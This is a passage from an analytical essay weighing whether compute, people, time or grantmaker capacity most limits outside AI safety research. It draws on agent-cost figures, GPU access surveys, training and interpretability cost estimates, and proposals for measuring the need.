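| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | up to $4 |

The gap is probably wider, since OpenAI's figure covers only agents, while outside budgets also have to pay for the GPUs that run the experiments. OpenAI's median researcher would use $600,000 worth of agents in 250 working days, as much as Coefficient gave Epoch AI in July for its whole organisation's compute. Fifty researchers working this way would use $30 million a year. Redwood's new funding, one of the largest grants in the field, comes to about $35 million a year and also has to pay salaries.

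These figures show how much OpenAI's researchers use, which may be far more than an outside group needs. OpenAI runs its own models, so it doesn't pay list prices, and its researchers presumably aren't billed. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), The Rundown AI's summary of the company's report, puts average agent running time at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

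Use is also rising too fast for a grant programme to keep up with. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If outside researchers' use grew as quickly, a budget that covered 21 days of use when approved would cover about five days two months later.

One question in OpenAI's report comes close to the $100,000 test. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%, or four people from a team of ten. This is strong evidence that agents are valuable, but the question compares having agents with having none. Someone who would give up four colleagues for the first $2,400 a day might be unwilling to give up even one for an additional $2,400.

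### GPUs at universities

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

Four GPUs are enough for a lot of safety research. A researcher who can use four A100s all year has about 35,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $98,000 at Lambda's price and is more than seven times an equal share of the CAIS cluster. The four GPUs can hold several copies of Qwen3.6-27B but not one copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Without a cloud budget, the researcher also can't get a quick answer by renting 32 GPUs for half an hour, as Kane did at MATS.

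Averages don't show how widely access to compute varies. Australian research institutions had 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). That is about one for every three users, which would be generous if users took turns, but would leave most with poor access if a few groups kept most of the GPUs. In Germany, *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counted 87 academic clusters. Twelve require a peer-reviewed proposal from most users, while nine grant access on a simple request. A doctoral student with a three-month project may never get onto a cluster that requires a proposal.

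In the United States, the universities with the most research activity had 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. Their researchers may need more compute, but they are also likely to have better machines on campus already. Some of the free compute therefore goes to people for whom compute isn't the binding constraint.

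The compute used to train notable models has doubled about every five months, so a lab that keeps the same four GPUs for a year can then train a model less than a fifth as large, relative to the leading models, as it could at the start. This matters a great deal to a group studying how training works, but hardly at all to one that sends questions to an API.

### People, time and permission

Many safety projects need no more than a few thousand dollars of compute. Gade and colleagues' work on Llama 2 and the experiment with 10,000 conversations each needed only a few hundred dollars. Some theoretical work needs only a laptop. More credits would let these researchers usefully repeat their tests on more models, but a second person might find a better question. Chen and colleagues found only a weak link between GPUs and citations in language processing, which fits this view.

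Funders say they are short of people. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Its recent grants suggest that the organisations it supports want people too. Coefficient recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. The $600,000 for Epoch's compute is less than 3% of one year's share of that money, though Epoch may have other compute budgets. FAR.AI listed a larger technical team first among its plans for the commitments it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

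Funding for the field is also growing much faster than anyone can train researchers. The funders in the November edition of *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because they count some money twice, include policy work, and lack 2025 figures for some funders. Even so, a field whose budget may have tripled in a year can afford a lot of GPUs. Funders can usually rent GPUs within weeks, but training an experienced researcher takes years.

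However, a foundation's money only helps researchers who can get a grant. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If 60 people had to give away $1.85 billion, each would be responsible for about $31 million a year, which would leave little time for small requests.

Coefficient's staff describe the same problem in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They had received no good applications for many critical gaps in the field and wanted to spend more time looking for people to fill them. That search takes far more staff time per dollar than their other grantmaking, so they closed a request for proposals to free up time, though they would have preferred to do both.

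Small awards remain hard to get despite the billions in funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Some of the others may have had weak proposals, but with an average award of $16,500, the fund could have supported many more for the cost of one senior researcher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund addresses the shortage of grantmakers better by letting about 40 people approve fast grants from personal budgets that total about $20 million.

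A researcher may therefore be unable to get compute because there are too few grantmakers. Programmes that hand out GPUs or credits can then be justified even if compute isn't scarce across the whole field. Accounts on a cluster are quick to open, and a wrong decision does little harm because an administrator can close the account.

Academics are short of time as well. Allen and Taufer say that professors at less wealthy institutions often write their own budgets, manage their own grants and teach more. The US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in its 2025 financial year, down from 26% before. At those rates, a researcher has to write about five proposals for each award, up from about four. Paying for someone else to teach a course might give a professor with a heavy teaching load time to use compute credits, which another $100,000 of credits won't do.

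A recipient's own institution can delay the use of even free access. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) describes receiving a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team at an American university. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, including free ones. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data, received an automatic ticket number, and still had no substantive answer eighteen days later. This is one case over a short period, but a company would count those 25 seats as access provided.

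### The Georgetown survey

The best-known direct evidence against the compute bottleneck is a survey that CSET published in 2023. CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry how they used compute, what role they thought it played in AI progress and how much a lack of it held them back.

More survey respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success. Talent also came ahead of compute as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they took up. They rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. Most chose grant funding as a useful form of government help, although many also chose compute.

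Academics spent less money on compute than researchers in industry but reported using similar amounts of hardware. The two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would stop them from contributing in future. Academics were more likely to say that their needs were growing faster than their access, but most didn't see compute as a major reason to leave academia for a company.

Researchers who used the most compute worried most about getting enough and were more likely to make it their top budget priority. This seems to contradict the two-input example, in which a group with plenty of compute should want more staff. The likely explanation is that heavy users do different work. Someone who trains large models has a high α in the formula and can be short of compute even with 100 GPUs, while a theorist may not use even one.

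CSET's survey is biased toward understating compute as a constraint, which would have been hard to avoid because researchers choose projects they have enough compute for. A professor who gave up on training models in 2019 and now studies the outputs of other people's models may honestly report that talent is the main limit, because he or she no longer thinks of the projects that a lack of compute ruled out.

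CSET's survey is also a limited guide to what safety researchers need today, because it covered AI researchers in general and predates agents that can do several hours of research work on their own. I expect a repeat of the survey today would find more demand for compute, especially for API queries.

### Work that can't go ahead without more compute

In some projects, extra researchers cannot make up for a lack of GPUs. Interpretability researchers, for example, often try to break a model's internal signals down into features, each of which stands for a concept such as a city or a coding error. They do this by training a second network on the signals. When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, they thought it quite likely that they had found only a small fraction of the features. Finding all of them, in every layer of the model, would have taken much more compute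 than training the model.

Suppose a model with 27 billion parameters has 64 layers, and each layer represents a token as 5,000 numbers. A dictionary of one million features for one layer needs 5,000 numbers to recognise each feature and another 5,000 to rebuild the signal from it, or 10 billion parameters in all. Training it on a billion tokens would take about 42 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Training dictionaries for all 64 layers would take about 2,700 GPU-hours and cost roughly $11,600 at Lambda's rate, which a university lab could afford.

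With 100 million features and ten billion tokens, the cost rises a thousandfold to $11.6 million. This would take 2.7 million GPU-hours, compared with about 1.7 million to train the original model on 15 trillion tokens. Efficient code can reduce the total by skipping inactive features. It's also unclear how many safety questions need a complete dictionary. Zou and colleagues found a useful direction for honesty at a tiny fraction of the cost.

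The case that compute is the binding constraint is stronger for studies of how training shapes behaviour, because each experiment requires training a model. Training the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example once costs about $520,000 at Lambda's price for A100s. Comparing two versions of the training data, with three runs of each to account for chance variation, costs about $3.1 million.

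The $100,000 test is misleading here. It favors hiring a researcher because $100,000 pays for only a fifth of one run, which is useless on its own, but the new researcher couldn't do the experiment either. When an experiment is useful only if it is funded in full, a funder has to compare what the whole experiment would achieve with what the same $3.1 million would achieve elsewhere. Six smaller runs might answer the question for much less, if the result holds for larger models.

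Forethought makes a similar point about companies. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers have been able to run fewer experiments close to that size. AI progress didn't slow as a result, which suggests that they learned enough from smaller experiments. This is more reassuring for someone looking for a better training method than for a safety researcher, who may be looking for a behaviour that appears only in the largest models.

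### When compute does the researcher's job

AI agents complicate the comparison, because money spent on them counts as compute but buys labour. Dividing OpenAI's $2,400 a day by its 5.7 agent workdays gives roughly $50 per agent-hour. This estimate is crude, since one figure is a median and the other an average, but it is about a third of the $150 an hour paid to human researchers in Anthropic's study.

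There is some evidence that agents speed up research where they are plentiful. According to The Rundown AI, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. If they do carry over, outside groups without a comparable budget for agents will fall further behind the systems they are trying to make safe.

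More agents also mean more results to check. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If an agent spends three hours on each task and a researcher needs half an hour to check each result, 5.7 agent workdays produce about 15 results, which take more than seven and a half hours to check. The researcher then has no time left to think of new questions, and another $100,000 of tokens would only produce more unchecked results.

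OpenAI ran into this problem in mathematics when it released a collection of results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in an argument, and revised another 14. Proofs are easier to check than most safety research, where a mistaken measure may not produce an error that is so easy to identify.

If the checking problem goes away, Forethought's formula suggests that compute will limit how much extra labour can speed up research. With equal weights on labour and compute and ρ = −0.4, unlimited labour would make research at most six times as fast on the same hardware. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is about 32 times. Either way, a group with good agents would eventually have more ideas than GPUs to try them on, and the agents also need chips to run. Compute is therefore more likely to become the binding constraint as automation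 improves, even for groups that are short of people today.

### Different answers for different researchers

Compute holds back a minority of expensive projects and some people with no budget, but not outside safety research in general. The table gives a judgement for common cases, based on the costs and examples above.

| Researcher and project | What probably runs out first | Value of $100,000 more compute |
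|---|---|---|
| Mathematician working on theory | time and ideas | very low |
| Student testing how released models answer | supervision, after the first few thousand dollars | low |
| Independent researcher without an institution | money, and eligibility for programmes | high at first, then low |
| University lab studying mid-sized open models | staff, or GPUs before a deadline | moderate |
| Team studying the internals of the largest open models | GPUs and engineers | high |
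| Group studying how training shapes behaviour | GPUs in large blocks | high only as part of a larger sum |
| Nonprofit testing the newest agents | access to unreleased models | moderate |
| Team using agents to do research | tokens, then people to check the results | high until checking fills the day |

Independent researchers are the easiest to help. Someone with no compute might gain more from their first $5,000 than an established lab would from $100,000, but many programmes require an institutional affiliation. The largest sums make the most sense for studies of training, and Geodesic's use of Isambard-AI is the clearest example.

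### Evidence that would settle it

Providers already have much of the evidence they would need, because a cluster's scheduling software records how long each job waits. If jobs wait for days throughout the year, users probably need more GPUs. If jobs wait only in the two weeks before a conference deadline, the provider could rent extra machines for those weeks. Wait times can overstate the need, however, because people will wait for free GPU time that they would never pay for. The provider could ask users to rank their jobs by importance and check whether the delayed ones ranked high.

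Unused credits would be evidence that compute isn't the binding constraint, but few programmes report them. Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or compute, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits for outside researchers. Seven reported no measure of use or results, and six didn't state how long the access lasted. Lavinda wants programmes to track how many recipients use their awards, how long they take to start and whether they continue.

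Those figures would help distinguish two kinds of waste. If a recipient never logs in, an IT department or an unpaid cloud bill may be blocking them. If they start at once and stop with half the balance left, they probably ran out of time or research questions. More compute wouldn't help in either case, but the first problem is easy to fix.

The most convincing evidence would come from giving researchers a choice. A programme could award $10,000 of credits, then offer to exchange them for a smaller sum of research money, set at random between $2,000 and $9,000. Recipients could spend the money on an assistant, data or travel, but not on their own pay. If most gave up the credits for $4,000, the programme would be buying them something they valued at less than half its price. If most kept the credits even when offered $9,000, they would need the compute.

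The rise in GPU prices during 2026 is a natural test of whether compute is the binding constraint on outside safety research. Groups short of compute should have cut experiments or moved to smaller models, while those with enough would have paid the higher prices and carried on. Funders could find out which happened from the next budget reports.

MATS could use its spending records to judge whether its compute budget in early 2026 was too small, because technical fellows starting in January can have nearly four times as much. If the new fellows spend nearly all of it and their mentors rate the extra experiments as worthwhile, the old budget was too small. If a typical fellow leaves half unspent, MATS could instead spend about $22,000 per person over 12 weeks on more of a mentor's time.
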